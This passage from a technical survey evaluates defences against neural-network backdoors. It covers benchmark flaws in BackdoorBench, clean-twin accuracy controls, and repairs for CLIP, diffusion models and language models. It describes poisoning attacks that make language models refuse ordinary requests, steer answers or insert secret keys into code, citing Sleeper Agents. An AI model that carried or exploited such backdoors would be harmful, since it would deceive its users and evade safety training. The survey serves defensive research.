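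The experiment also left out fine-tuning, the second half of Fine-Pruning. Riaño and colleagues expect fine-tuning to restore accuracy rather than remove the backdoor, but in the 2018 experiments it also weakened the speech backdoor further.

A defender can detect this poison from the timing of the camera's reports, without using a neural network. Riaño and colleagues built a detector that measures how those reports are distributed over each recording. With a false-positive rate of 1% on clean recordings, it caught every poisoned recording from the two stronger versions of the attack and 93% to 94% of those from the weakest. An attacker who expected this check could try to preserve the statistics it uses, and Riaño and colleagues don't claim that the detector would still work in that case.

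## How far can the published results be trusted?

People who design a defence usually also choose the attacks, train the poisoned networks and set up the rival methods. Wu and colleagues built BackdoorBench to make comparisons between defences more consistent. It provides shared code for 20 attacks and 32 defences, ready-made poisoned networks and a public table of results. Xu and colleagues counted 252 papers that cite it. The benchmark isn't entirely neutral, because several of its designers also developed the defences FT-SAM, SAU and PDB.

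### What BackdoorBench measures

In their main tests, Wu and colleagues ran 12 attacks against 16 defences on four datasets and four architectures, at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. This gave 11,492 results. To sum up each one, they use the defence effectiveness rating,

$$\mathrm{DER}=\frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\mathrm{ASR}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\mathrm{CA}})+1}{2},$$

where $\Delta_{\mathrm{ASR}}$ is the fall in attack success and $\Delta_{\mathrm{CA}}$ the fall in clean accuracy. A perfect defence scores 1, and one that changes nothing scores 0.5. Suppose a defence ruins a ten-class network, so that attack success falls from 100% to 10% and accuracy from 93% to 10%. Its rating is (0.90 − 0.83 + 1)/2 = 0.535, slightly better than leaving the backdoor in place.

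Most defences had much lower ratings on Tiny ImageNet, the largest of the four datasets. Repaired networks gave triggered pictures their correct labels less often on datasets with more classes, even when the trigger no longer made the networks predict the attacker's class.

More poison sometimes made a backdoor easier to remove. With the label-consistent attack at a poisoning rate of 5%, all 500 pictures that ABL isolated were clean, so it unlearned the wrong ones. At 10%, all 500 were poisoned. Fine-tuning also worked much better at 10%. Wu and colleagues think this is because the poisoned network classified only 92% of the fine-tuning pictures correctly, compared with 99% at 5%, which left more for fine-tuning to change. But at 10% a clean-label attack has poisoned every picture in the target class, so a defense's success at that rate is weak evidence that it would stop an attacker who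 poisons fewer pictures to avoid detection.

### What 183 papers tested

Abad and colleagues examined how researchers evaluated defences in 183 papers from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading conferences. Researchers tested about 73% of the defences on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes. The five most common attacks dated from 2021 or earlier, and most papers focused on visible triggers and false labels.

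About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knows the defence (55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences). These figures may overstate how well the defences were tested, since a paper can consider such an attacker without testing a strong one. Only 48% of the AI papers and 39% of the security papers reported clean accuracy, though some defences only detect poisoned inputs and leave the network unchanged.

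Abad and colleagues then tested 16 defences themselves on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. They used three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. They ran the defences against five attacks (BadNets, Blend, WaNet, AdvDoor and Narcissus) at poisoning rates of up to 20%, and also on unpoisoned data. The 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time.

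They kept each defence's default settings, which they consider the only fair and realistic choice, though they acknowledge that this probably understates how well several methods work. They tested none of the pruning methods, so their results apply mainly to training-time defences and fine-tuning.

### From CIFAR-100 to ImageNet

The table gives average attack success and clean accuracy at a poisoning rate of 5%. Without an attack or a defence, the four architectures averaged about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 69% on ImageNet-1K. Trap and Replace is designed to confine the backdoor to a part of the network that the defender can replace. Metasift is a data filter for finding a clean subset before training.

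| Defence | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|
| NAD | 20.5% / 61.8% | 50.0% / 0.1% |
| PDB | 22.0% / 62.2% | Not completed |
| I-BAU | 25.9% / 38.6% | 4.4% / 1.7% |
| CBD | 13.2% / 46.4% | 58.9% / 30.5% |
| Trap and Replace | 17.9% / 53.3% | 11.0% / 14.4% |
| Metasift | 47.5% / 12.2% | 0.5% / 71.1% |

NAD and PDB did best on CIFAR-100. Against the easier triggers, they cut attack success to 1% or less and kept accuracy between 60% and 70%. They did worse against Narcissus, which raised their average attack success.

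On ImageNet-1K, only Metasift stopped the attacks and kept the network useful. NAD reduced accuracy to 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. ABL reduced it to 0.2% or less at every poisoning rate above zero. PDB didn't finish within the ten-hour limit.

Metasift's result is less general than it looks. Even without a defence, the AdvDoor and Narcissus attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time on ImageNet-1K, too rarely to test Metasift there. The three remaining attacks all use false labels. On CIFAR-100, Metasift reduced accuracy to about 12% even when the data contained no poison.

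The tests by Abad and colleagues show that a defender can't expect default settings developed on small pictures to work on ImageNet. They don't prove that repairing a network is hopeless on large photographs, because they didn't include FT-SAM. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, FT-SAM stopped five of eight attacks on a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

### Vision transformers and repeated runs

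Many defences worked worst on the vision transformer, although it was the most accurate of the four architectures on CIFAR-100 before any defence was applied, at 91% compared with 72% to 79% for the convolutional networks. Trap and Replace reduced average attack success to about 7% on DenseNet-121 but only to about 51% on the transformer. On MNIST, many defences greatly reduced the transformer's accuracy while preserving that of all three convolutional networks.

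Abad and colleagues attribute this to designs tuned for convolutional networks. The transformer did well on ImageNet-1K with Metasift, but Metasift selects data rather than repairing the network, so it depends less on the architecture.

The architecture also affects how well an attack works before any defence is applied. On CIFAR-100, Blend succeeded 37% of the time on VGG-19 and 99% on the transformer. An attack success rate of 30% after a defence would therefore be a small improvement for VGG-19 and a large one for the transformer. Wu and colleagues found that WaNet and other attacks whose changes vary from picture to picture generally worked less well on VGG-19 than on networks with shortcut connections. They suggest that the shortcuts strengthen the backdoor's signal.

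Results can vary even when nothing in the setup changes. Abad and colleagues ran each defence ten times against BadNets on a ResNet-18, with 0.5% of CIFAR-100 poisoned. Accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success fluctuated widely for more than half. A ranking based on one run of each defence could easily change if the runs were repeated.

### Running the defence on a clean twin

Papers usually report a defence's cost as the accuracy that a poisoned network loses. Some of that loss may have nothing to do with the backdoor, because the defence might damage any network. Xu and colleagues measure this damage by running the same defence on a twin, a network trained with the same recipe and random seed but without the poison. If $Q$ is clean accuracy and $\mathcal{D}$ the defence, the two quantities are

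$$\text{reported cost}=Q(\theta_{\text{pois}})-Q(\mathcal{D}\theta_{\text{pois}}),\qquad \text{tare}=Q(\theta_{\text{twin}})-Q(\mathcal{D}\theta_{\text{twin}}).$$

The tare of a container is its empty weight, which has to come off the scale's reading. The method's name, TARE, comes from this.

BackdoorBench doesn't accept a poisoning rate of zero, so most twins were trained on 50,000 pictures, ten of them poisoned. Xu and colleagues used a twin only if the trigger worked on it less than 5% of the time. When they bypassed BackdoorBench's restriction and trained some twins with no poison, the tare changed by at most 0.35 points.

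The defense I-BAU trains a network to ignore patterns that cause errors. It lowered the accuracy of clean networks from 93.71% to 88.01%, a loss of 5.70 points. Networks poisoned with BadNets fell from 91.64% to 87.79%, a loss of 3.85 points. Since the clean networks lost more accuracy and had no backdoor to remove, the loss reported for I-BAU can't be the result of removing a backdoor.

The table gives the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues trained 11 pairs of networks. Neural Cleanse repairs a network only if it detects a backdoor, and it falsely detected backdoors in five of the 11 clean twins.

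| Defence | Poisoned network (BadNets) | Clean twin |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 |
| Fine-Pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 |
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 |
| ABL | 9.4 | 33.2 |

The twin's loss matters because a defender seldom knows whether a network contains a backdoor. If the probability is $p$, the expected loss is

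$$(1-p)\times\text{tare}+p\times\text{reported cost}.$$

At $p=0.1$, this loss is 0.22 points for fine-tuning and 0.92 for Fine-Pruning, although Fine-Pruning appears to lose fewer points when only poisoned networks are considered.

ABL ruined 41 of 50 twins across the training recipes of seven attacks. Almost all the pictures it unlearns in a twin are clean. The damage was much smaller in other tests. In its designers' tests, ABL lowered accuracy on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 by less than a point, and in Abad and colleagues' runs on unpoisoned CIFAR-100, average accuracy was about the same with ABL as without a defence. The damage must depend on the implementation or its settings, so a defender would have to check these before using ABL on data that may be clean.

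### Why some defences seemed to improve accuracy

BackdoorBench trains most of its networks for 100 passes through the data and gradually shrinks the step size, which lets the weights settle. For WaNet, BPP and the input-aware attack, it uses step-size schedules from the attacks' original code, which trained for 600 to 1,000 passes. Those schedules shrink the step size after 100, 200, 300 and 400 passes, but BackdoorBench stops training at 100, so the step size never shrinks for these three attacks.

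The resulting networks are less accurate than they should be because their training is unfinished. A defence that fine-tunes them can therefore raise their accuracy even if it doesn't remove a backdoor. To test this, Xu and colleagues swapped the training schedules of WaNet and BadNets and changed nothing else. The table gives the clean twins' tare, averaged over fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and NAD. A negative tare is a gain in accuracy.

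| Training recipe | Step size | Twin's accuracy before the defence | Average tare |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | Constant, as supplied | 91.50% | −1.84 |
| WaNet | Shrinking | 94.18% | +0.78 |
| BadNets | Shrinking, as supplied | 93.71% | +0.50 |
| BadNets | Constant | 91.09% | −2.08 |

The sign followed the schedule in 131 of 132 individual comparisons. Xu and colleagues reproduced the effect with BackdoorBox, a separate toolkit. Its WaNet recipe trains for 200 passes. When they cut this to 100 without adjusting the schedule, fine-tuning appeared to improve the twins by 6.1 points. These experiments cover only convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

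BackdoorBench's rating does not show the problem, because the term $\max(0,\Delta_{\mathrm{CA}})$ counts any gain in accuracy as zero. Removing this limit would be worse, because the rating would then reward the defence for the gain. Xu and colleagues propose comparing the repaired network with a properly trained clean one instead.

The schedule also affected published claims. Xu and colleagues read 48 papers that cite BackdoorBench and propose a defence against backdoors already in a network or dataset. In two of them, a claim that the defence didn't reduce accuracy depended on the undertrained networks. One method, CGD, had a reported accuracy gain of 3.4% against WaNet. When Xu and colleagues ran CGD's code, the clean twin gained 2.43 points, about two thirds of what the poisoned network gained. With shrinking steps, the twin lost 0.41 points. PDB's average accuracy gain on Tiny ImageNet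 also came entirely from WaNet and BPP, although Xu and colleagues didn't rerun that experiment.

None of this changes the order of defences within one attack. If two defences start from the same network, the difference between their costs is

$$\big[Q(\theta)-Q(\mathcal{D}_1\theta)\big]-\big[Q(\theta)-Q(\mathcal{D}_2\theta)\big]=Q(\mathcal{D}_2\theta)-Q(\mathcal{D}_1\theta),$$

and the starting accuracy cancels out. When Xu and colleagues recalculated the ratings of eight defences against a clean reference network, none of the 28 pairs changed places. Retraining the poisoned networks is a bigger change, since the schedule also affects how easily a defence removes the backdoor. With WaNet retrained on shrinking steps, three of the 28 pairs swapped, but none of those three differences had been reliable in the first place.

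The constant step size also made the WaNet attack unreliable. In three of 11 networks, the trigger worked only 37% to 75% of the time before any defence was applied, while clean accuracy looked normal. When the step size shrank during training, the backdoor worked in all 11. A researcher who trains one network with a constant step size and doesn't check the attack first could credit a defence with stopping a backdoor that was already unreliable.

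### How BackdoorBench chose ANP's threshold

BackdoorBench tries many mask thresholds for ANP and discards those that lower accuracy by more than a tenth of its original value. From the rest, it keeps the threshold with the lowest attack success rate on the test set, a rate that a real defender can't measure.

Xu and colleagues instead pruned as much as the same accuracy limit allows, a rule that a defender could follow. This raised ANP's tare in the BadNets test from 2.49 to 6.44 points. The two rules chose the same threshold in 97 of 110 runs on poisoned networks but in only 35 of 110 on twins. A clean network has no backdoor to remove, so the original rule chooses the threshold based on small random differences in attack success and often prunes very little.

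ANP still removed the BadNets backdoor from all 11 networks under the new rule, so the original rule mainly understated what ANP does to a clean network. But the new figure depends on how much accuracy ANP is allowed to lose. When Xu and colleagues set the limit at two points in separate tests with their own code, ANP left average attack success at 51% and removed the backdoor from only three of 14 networks.

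### Losses that overall accuracy conceals

Even a correctly measured change in overall accuracy can hide serious damage. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, compare each class before and after a repair. If $A_c$ is the accuracy on class $c$, that class's loss is

$$D_c=\max\big(0,\;A_c(\text{before})-A_c(\text{after})\big).$$

A repair can raise overall accuracy while sharply lowering accuracy on one class, because gains in other classes offset the loss. D3 is a repair method that pushes the weights away from those of the backdoored network. On CIFAR-100, it cut the success rate of the input-aware attack to 0.05% and raised overall accuracy by 0.72 points, but the worst-affected class lost between 24 and 26 points in each of three repetitions.

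Checking only the attacker's target class wouldn't be enough, because the harm wasn't limited to that class. The classes affected varied with the repair method and the conditions.

### Which comparisons remain usable

Comparisons are most reliable when one study ran several defences on the same poisoned networks and found large differences in attack success. For example, in Zhu and colleagues' test of ten attacks on CIFAR-10, FT-SAM stopped far more attacks than ANP, and errors in measuring accuracy can't explain the gap. That test's average accuracies are less informative because the ten attacks include WaNet and the input-aware attack.

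Attack success rates from different studies aren't comparable, even when the attack and defence have the same names. Xu and colleagues used their own code to train networks poisoned with BadNets, with the same patch and clean-set size as BackdoorBench and a similar architecture. Fine-tuning left attack success at 37%, compared with 1.5% in BackdoorBench, and NAD left it at 48%, compared with 1.4%. Their networks trained for 40 passes with large steps, whereas BackdoorBench's trained for 100 with small ones. When they copied BackdoorBench's recipe, the figures fell to 2.0% and 2.4%.

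Such differences in training may explain some of the contradictory results for ABL, DBD and I-BAU. Because of them, a gap of a few points between two papers is almost no evidence that one defence is better. The same is true of a gap within one paper if the paper reports only one run of each method.

Accuracy losses need a clean control before they can guide a choice of defence. Making an exact twin requires knowing which examples are poisoned, but Xu and colleagues found that an independently trained clean network gave nearly the same result for fine-tuning, NAD, Fine-Pruning and SAU, with average errors of 0.12 to 0.68 points. For Neural Cleanse, I-BAU, ANP and ABL, the errors ranged from 1.6 to 6.8 points because these methods vary so much from run to run. A defender would have to average over several clean networks to measure the accuracy lost with these four methods.

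## Do these methods work beyond classifiers?

The comparisons that remain usable all come from networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. Language models and image generators have no such list, so attacks on them don't aim for a wrong label. An attacker may instead want a language model to refuse ordinary requests, or an image generator to draw a zebra when the user asks for a dog. A classifier defence can run on these models only after the parts of it that depend on classes are replaced.

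### What each method takes from classification

In the table, "yes" means that the method's own rule needs the property. The last requirement also applies to the original evaluations of all these methods, which measured success by the reduction in wrong labels.

| Method | Class labels | One target class | Loss that falls early | Channels or batch normalisation | Failure means a wrong label | Possible substitute |
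|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | No | No | No | No | No | None needed if each example has its own loss |
| Simulated poison | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | False captions or false continuations |
| EPIC | Yes | No | No | No | No | Groups of similar documents |
| ABL | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Loss on each caption or document |
| CBD | No | Indirectly | Yes | No | No | Loss on each caption or document |
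| DBD | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Separate training on pictures and on text |
| PDB | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | A reversible change to the output |
| Fine-Pruning | To decide when to stop | No | No | Yes | No | Attention heads, and loss on clean text |
| ANP | No | No | No | Yes | No | Other units of the network |
| CLP | No | No | No | Yes | No | Spectral norms of other weight matrices |
| NAD | No | No | No | Yes | No | Outputs of transformer layers |
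| SAU | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Altered word vectors, and unwanted text |
| FT-SAM | No | No | No | No | No | Any training loss |

Labels are the easiest part to replace. A caption can serve as the label of a picture, and in text each word serves as the label for the words before it. Language models learn by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}}=-\sum_{t}\log P(x_t\mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_t$ is the word or part of a word (token) at position $t$. FT-SAM needs nothing more than a loss like this one. EPIC needs more, because it compares each example with others of the same class, so a defender would have to sort the documents into groups first.

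Other methods are harder to adapt. PDB's reversible shift of labels has no obvious equivalent in free text. DP-SGD clips each example's gradient, but when a model learns by comparing the examples in a batch, no example has a gradient that depends on it alone. Methods that slightly alter images can't make equally small changes to words, though they can change the vectors that represent words inside the model.

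### Image-text models

CLIP (contrastive language-image pre-training) learns from pictures and their captions. One network turns picture $j$ into a vector $I_j$ and another turns its caption into a vector $T_j$. For a batch of $N$ pairs, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CLIP}}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\langle I_j,T_j\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{\langle I_j,T_j\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\langle I_k,T_j\rangle/\tau}}\right],$$

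where $\tau$ is a learned constant. This draws each picture towards its own caption and away from the others. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with captions such as "a photo of a banana" and picks the closest.

In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) put a trigger on 1,500 of 3 million training pictures and gave those 1,500 captions about bananas. The trained model then classified almost every triggered picture as a banana. With 75 poisoned picture-caption pairs, or 0.0025% of the data, the attack still succeeded 95% of the time.

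Their repair fine-tunes the model on 100,000 clean pairs with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CleanCLIP}}=\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CLIP}}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SS}} .$$

The added term has the same form as the CLIP loss, but it matches each picture and each caption with an altered copy of itself. The model therefore learns about pictures and captions separately, which weakens the link between the trigger and the word "banana". The table gives attack success followed by accuracy on ImageNet.

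| Treatment | BadNets | Blend | WaNet | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% / 19.1% | 99.5% / 18.3% | 99.2% / 18.8% | 83.6% / 19.3% |
| ABL, during training | 99.9% / 18.4% | 99.4% / 19.4% | 99.7% / 19.8% | 88.2% / 19.0% |
| Fine-tuning with CLIP's loss | 99.8% / 18.5% | 99.0% / 17.8% | 98.0% / 17.9% | 70.1% / 18.4% |
| Fine-tuning with the added term | 0.9% / 13.1% | 0.5% / 11.1% | 0.02% / 12.8% | 0.9% / 13.4% |
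| CleanCLIP | 10.5% / 18.1% | 9.8% / 18.1% | 0.1% / 18.7% | 11.1% / 19.0% |

The added term removes the backdoor, and CLIP's own loss preserves the match between pictures and words. Accuracy is low throughout because 3 million pairs is little training data for CLIP. Bansal and colleagues also used fine-tuning to poison the publicly available CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs. On that model, CleanCLIP reduced attack success from 94.6% to 17%, while accuracy fell from 58.4% to 57%.

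ABL failed even though it identified 65% of the BadNets pictures. It left about 530 in the dataset, seven times as many as the 75 that sufficed in the smaller attack. Against the label-consistent attack, it found only three of the 1,500 poisoned pictures, because their captions described them accurately and so their loss did not stand out.

Adding the same term during initial training on the poisoned data also failed against three of the four attacks, which still succeeded at least 88% of the time. Two methods from Baharan Mirzasoleiman's group, which also developed EPIC and friendly noise, change initial training more radically. RoCLIP (2023) keeps a large, changing pool of random captions. Every few passes through the data, it matches each picture with the most similar caption in the pool instead of its own. A picture of a dog with a false caption about bananas should then often get a caption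 about dogs. The group reported that RoCLIP cut the success rate of targeted poisoning from 93.75% to 12.5% and stopped backdoors from working.

SafeCLIP (2024) starts by training on pictures and captions separately, much as DBD learns features before labels. It then measures how well each picture fits its caption and divides the pairs into a safe set and a risky set. Only the safe pairs train the link between pictures and words, while the risky ones continue to train each side separately. The safe set grows as training continues. This reduced the success rate of targeted poisoning and the tested backdoors to 0% without lowering CLIP's performance. Because the method identifies risky pairs by their mismatched captions, a poisoned picture with a truthful caption should be harder to isolate.

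All these studies test CLIP as a classifier, so they measure how often it assigns the wrong label. They change how the model learns, but they provide little evidence about models that generate text or images.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. During training, it receives real pictures with noise added and learns to predict the noise. Its loss is the squared difference between the added and predicted noise, so the loss doesn't involve classes.

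Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diff-Cleanse*, studied models that generate pictures without a text prompt. In these attacks, the trigger is a pattern added to the starting noise, and it makes the model generate the attacker's picture or a picture of the attacker's chosen kind. The repair has three steps:

1. Search for a pattern that makes the generated pictures unusually alike. This stands in for the unknown trigger.
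2. Score each channel's importance to ordinary generation and to generation with the reconstructed trigger. Prune the channels where the two scores differ most.
3. Fine-tune the model on clean pictures, while keeping its predictions on them close to those of the unpruned model.

The importance of channel $i$, with weights $\theta_{ik}$, on inputs $X$ is approximately

$$\mathcal{I}(\theta_i,X)=\sum_k\Big|\theta_{ik}\sum_{t>\mathcal{T}}\nabla_{\theta_{ik}}\mathcal{L}_t(\theta,X)\Big| ,$$

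where $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the loss at noise level $t$ and the sum leaves out levels up to a threshold $\mathcal{T}$. A weight matters if it is large and the loss is sensitive to it.

Jiang and colleagues' method pruned 1% to 2% of the channels and cut attack success by 78 to 100 percentage points, almost to zero. A method that pruned the channels least useful for ordinary generation, much like Fine-Pruning, had to remove 7% to 13%. Jiang and colleagues measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is lower for better models. FID rose by about 3 to 4 points with their method and by 4 to 8 with the other. Fine-tuning on pictures generated by the backdoored model itself worked about as well as fine-tuning on real ones.

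The first step replaces the assumption of one target class with the similar assumption that triggered outputs resemble each other. This fits the attacks tested, but it would fail if an attacker's trigger subtly changed many different pictures.

Pruning has done much worse without a reconstructed trigger. *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (2024) applied ANP to a diffusion model that cleans up pictures before a classifier sees them. Even with the full clean dataset, ANP got attack success below 20% only by also reducing the classifier's clean accuracy to below 25%. The suggested reason is that this attack ties the backdoor to ordinary noise removal, so the same neurons do both. Because the attacks differ, the two results don't show which pruning method is better, but this one shows that ANP's criterion can fail on a model with a different task.

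In text-to-image models, the trigger is usually a word or phrase in the prompt. *Sealing The Backdoor* (2025) describes Diff-Cleanse as having limited effect on such attacks and uses distillation instead. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, looked at when the backdoor acts during generation. They compared the noise predictions of neighbouring steps,

$$\mathrm{TNC}_t=\mathrm{MSE}\big(\hat\epsilon_t,\hat\epsilon_{t-1}\big),$$

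where MSE is the mean squared difference. Triggered prompts caused sudden jumps at certain steps, whereas clean prompts didn't. Their repair takes one suspicious prompt, makes 100 variations of it, and fine-tunes the model only on the steps with jumps. The table gives averages over four attacks on Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. UCE and REFACT edit what a model associates with a word.

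| Treatment | Attack success | FID on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 42.9 |
| REFACT | 48.5% | 43.0 |
| UCE | 23.2% | 90.2 |
| Fine-tuning on all steps | 29.7% | 43.5 |
| Fine-tuning on the suspicious steps | 1.5% | 42.4 |

Repairing a generative model requires restoring the correct output as well as removing the attacker's. In one of the attacks, the prompt "beautiful dog" makes the model draw a zebra. UCE broke that link, but the model couldn't draw the dog properly afterwards. Someone defending a classifier could count this as a success, since the attacker's output no longer appears.

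Fine-tuning on all steps for four times as long also removed one of the backdoors, but it reduced picture quality more. The method needs a detector that has already caught a triggered prompt and a clean model that shows what the picture should look like. In the main tests, that clean model was the original Stable Diffusion v1.4. A defender who has the original could use it instead, so the repair is worthwhile mainly when the backdoored copy has learned something else useful.

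### What pruning a sentiment classifier shows

*Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* has a broader title than its experiments support. It tests BERT, a language model from 2018, as a classifier that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and does not generate text.

The six strategies prune attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words. One ranks heads by the size of their gradients on clean data, and another adds a penalty on the weights to this ranking. A third removes the heads whose outputs vary least, pruning more in later layers. A fourth removes heads at random and combines several pruned models, a fifth learns by trial and error which heads to remove, and a sixth removes the heads with the least uncertain outputs. The table shows how often negative sentences with a trigger were classified as positive, followed by accuracy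 on clean data.

| Defence | Trigger in sentence structure | Trigger in writing style |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 41.7% / 91.9% | 35.4% / 92.3% |
| Fine-tuning, larger steps | 33.4% / 91.5% | 28.2% / 91.3% |
| Gradient ranking | 31.7% / 91.6% | 30.3% / 91.3% |
| Gradient ranking with a weight penalty | 33.6% / 92.7% | 31.6% / 91.0% |
| Least variation | 37.4% / 92.6% | 33.0% / 92.5% |
| Random, combined | 37.5% / 92.4% | 32.3% / 92.6% |
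| Trial and error | 35.5% / 92.7% | 28.1% / 92.8% |
| Least uncertainty | 37.4% / 92.6% | 29.5% / 92.6% |

Fine-tuning with larger steps worked almost as well as the best pruning strategy in each column, but at least 28% of the triggered sentences still came out wrong. The backdoor may not have caused some of these errors, because rewriting a sentence in the style of poetry can confuse any model, and the comparison doesn't include an unpoisoned model to measure this effect.

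The experiment shows that a defender can remove attention heads from a transformer with little loss of performance on a simple task. It doesn't show whether a pruned model would still write coherently, or whether pruning would stop a trigger that affects hundreds of words of output. The stopping rule, a minimum accuracy of 85%, would also need a substitute when there are no labels to measure accuracy against.

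### Training objectives for text generation

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues reported in *Sleeper Agents* that backdoors in language models could persist through safety training. Ordinary fine-tuning and adversarial training did not fully remove them. Later researchers therefore looked for training objectives that specifically target backdoors.

Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, proposed one that needs neither labels nor a target class. They observed that a trigger makes a backdoored model's internal representation change abruptly from one layer to the next. If $H_t^{(l)}$ is the representation of token $t$ after layer $l$, the inconsistency of a model with $N$ layers on a text of $T$ tokens is

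$$L_{\mathrm{cons}}=\frac{1}{(N-1)\,T}\sum_{l=2}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(1-\cos\big(H_t^{(l)},H_t^{(l-1)}\big)\Big).$$

CROW doesn't know the trigger, so it changes the word vectors of clean text slightly in the direction that most increases this inconsistency. It then trains the model to minimise

$$L_{\mathrm{total}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}}+\alpha\,L_{\mathrm{cons}}^{\mathrm{adv}},$$

where the second term is the inconsistency on the altered text. The reasoning resembles that behind CLP. If each of 32 layers enlarged a small disturbance by 10%, it would be 21 times as large at the end. Layers that preserve its size give a trigger less power.

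The table gives the average success of five attacks. "Steering" makes the model's answers hostile or biased, and "refusal" makes it turn down ordinary requests. The pruning method removes small weights.

| Model and behaviour | None | Fine-tuning | Pruning | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, steering | 57.2% | 30.3% | 54.5% | 2.1% |
| Llama-2-13B, refusal | 90.1% | 63.0% | 66.6% | 7.0% |
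| Mistral-7B, steering | 53.3% | 42.5% | 17.9% | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | 85.3% | 78.4% | 58.1% | 1.7% |

CROW used 100 clean examples and took less than four minutes per model. One refusal backdoor in Llama-2-13B, based on *Sleeper Agents*, succeeded 92.7% of the time before repair, 52.8% after fine-tuning and never after CROW. CROW did worse than its average against some backdoors, such as one with several trigger words that still worked 25% of the time on the same model.

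These tests are also evidence about pruning in models that generate text. Pruning Mistral-7B roughly halved its helpfulness score, and the refusal backdoors still worked more than half the time. ANP and CLP choose neurons in other ways, so they might still work.

CROW's effect on helpfulness depends on the point of comparison. On Llama-2-13B with steering backdoors, CROW raised the average score from 2.7 out of 10 to 4.6, while fine-tuning raised it to 5.5. Xu and colleagues found the same problem with classifiers, where comparing against a damaged starting model can hide the harm a defence does.

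*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) tested CROW on two newer 4-billion-parameter models, with six attacks on each. BD-VAX plants backdoors in copies of the model, compares the weights to find suspicious components, and then fine-tunes. Capability loss is the average relative drop on standard tests, so a negative value is a gain.

| Defence | Needs the trigger | Gemma 3: attack success | Gemma 3: capability loss | Qwen3: attack success | Qwen3: capability loss |
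|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | No | 69.3% | −0.8% | 65.4% | −2.0% |
| Fine-tuning on triggered prompts | Yes | 29.4% | −0.7% | 29.6% | −1.9% |
| CROW | No | 5.0% | 14.8% | 63.3% | 4.5% |
| BD-VAX | No | 37.6% | −1.6% | 27.8% | −3.9% |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% | 0.5% | 5.0% | 0.7% |

CROW removed most backdoors from Gemma but damaged the model, and the share of harmful prompts Gemma answered rose by 20 percentage points. CROW barely worked on Qwen. According to the CROW paper, $\alpha$ needs careful tuning, so better settings might help, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger has no direct way to find them.

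### Removing a direction from the weights

Kim and colleagues' method, NEEDLE, requires no training. It extends an edit by Karayalçin and colleagues that removes the backdoor's direction from the weights of vision transformers. In a language model, this direction overlaps with those involved in refusing harmful requests. Removing only the backdoor's direction from one Gemma model increased harmful answers by 14 percentage points.

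NEEDLE therefore protects four directions associated with refusal. Let $b$ be the backdoor's direction, $R$ a matrix whose columns are the refusal directions, and $W$ a weight matrix that writes to the shared representation. The edit is

$$W'=W-\frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\lVert u\rVert_2^2},\qquad u=(I-RR^\top)\,b .$$

The vector $u$ is the part of the backdoor's direction that is orthogonal to refusal. After the edit, $b^\top W'=0$, so the matrix's output has no component along the backdoor's direction. Its effect on refusal is unchanged, because $R^\top W'=R^\top W$. A second correction handles changes that accumulate across layers. In the same test, the increase in harmful answers shrank to 6 points.

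NEEDLE removed every backdoor that inserted a secret key into code. Fine-tuning on triggered prompts left these backdoors working at least 84% of the time, probably because the training examples were general instructions rather than programming tasks. Refusal backdoors were harder for NEEDLE to remove and still worked up to 15.5% of the time, because the behaviour it has to remove resembles the behaviour it protects.

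Other recent methods look for the direction without the trigger:

- *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) deals with models that answer questions about pictures. It fine-tunes a comparison model on a few clean examples, identifies the directions of weight change that belong to the backdoor, and removes them in one step. Attack success fell almost to zero in every setting tested.
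- *Plato's Form* (2026) builds a prototype of a backdoor from pairs of clean and backdoored models. It then suppresses the parts of a suspicious model's weights that align with the prototype. It did better than six other defences on two language models, for both classification and text generation, and did little harm to clean models.
- *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) uses a backdoor planted by the defender to remove an unknown one through internal mechanisms that the two share.
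- *Lethe* (2025) doesn't look for a direction at all. It trains a model on a small clean set and merges its weights with those of the backdoored model to dilute the backdoor.

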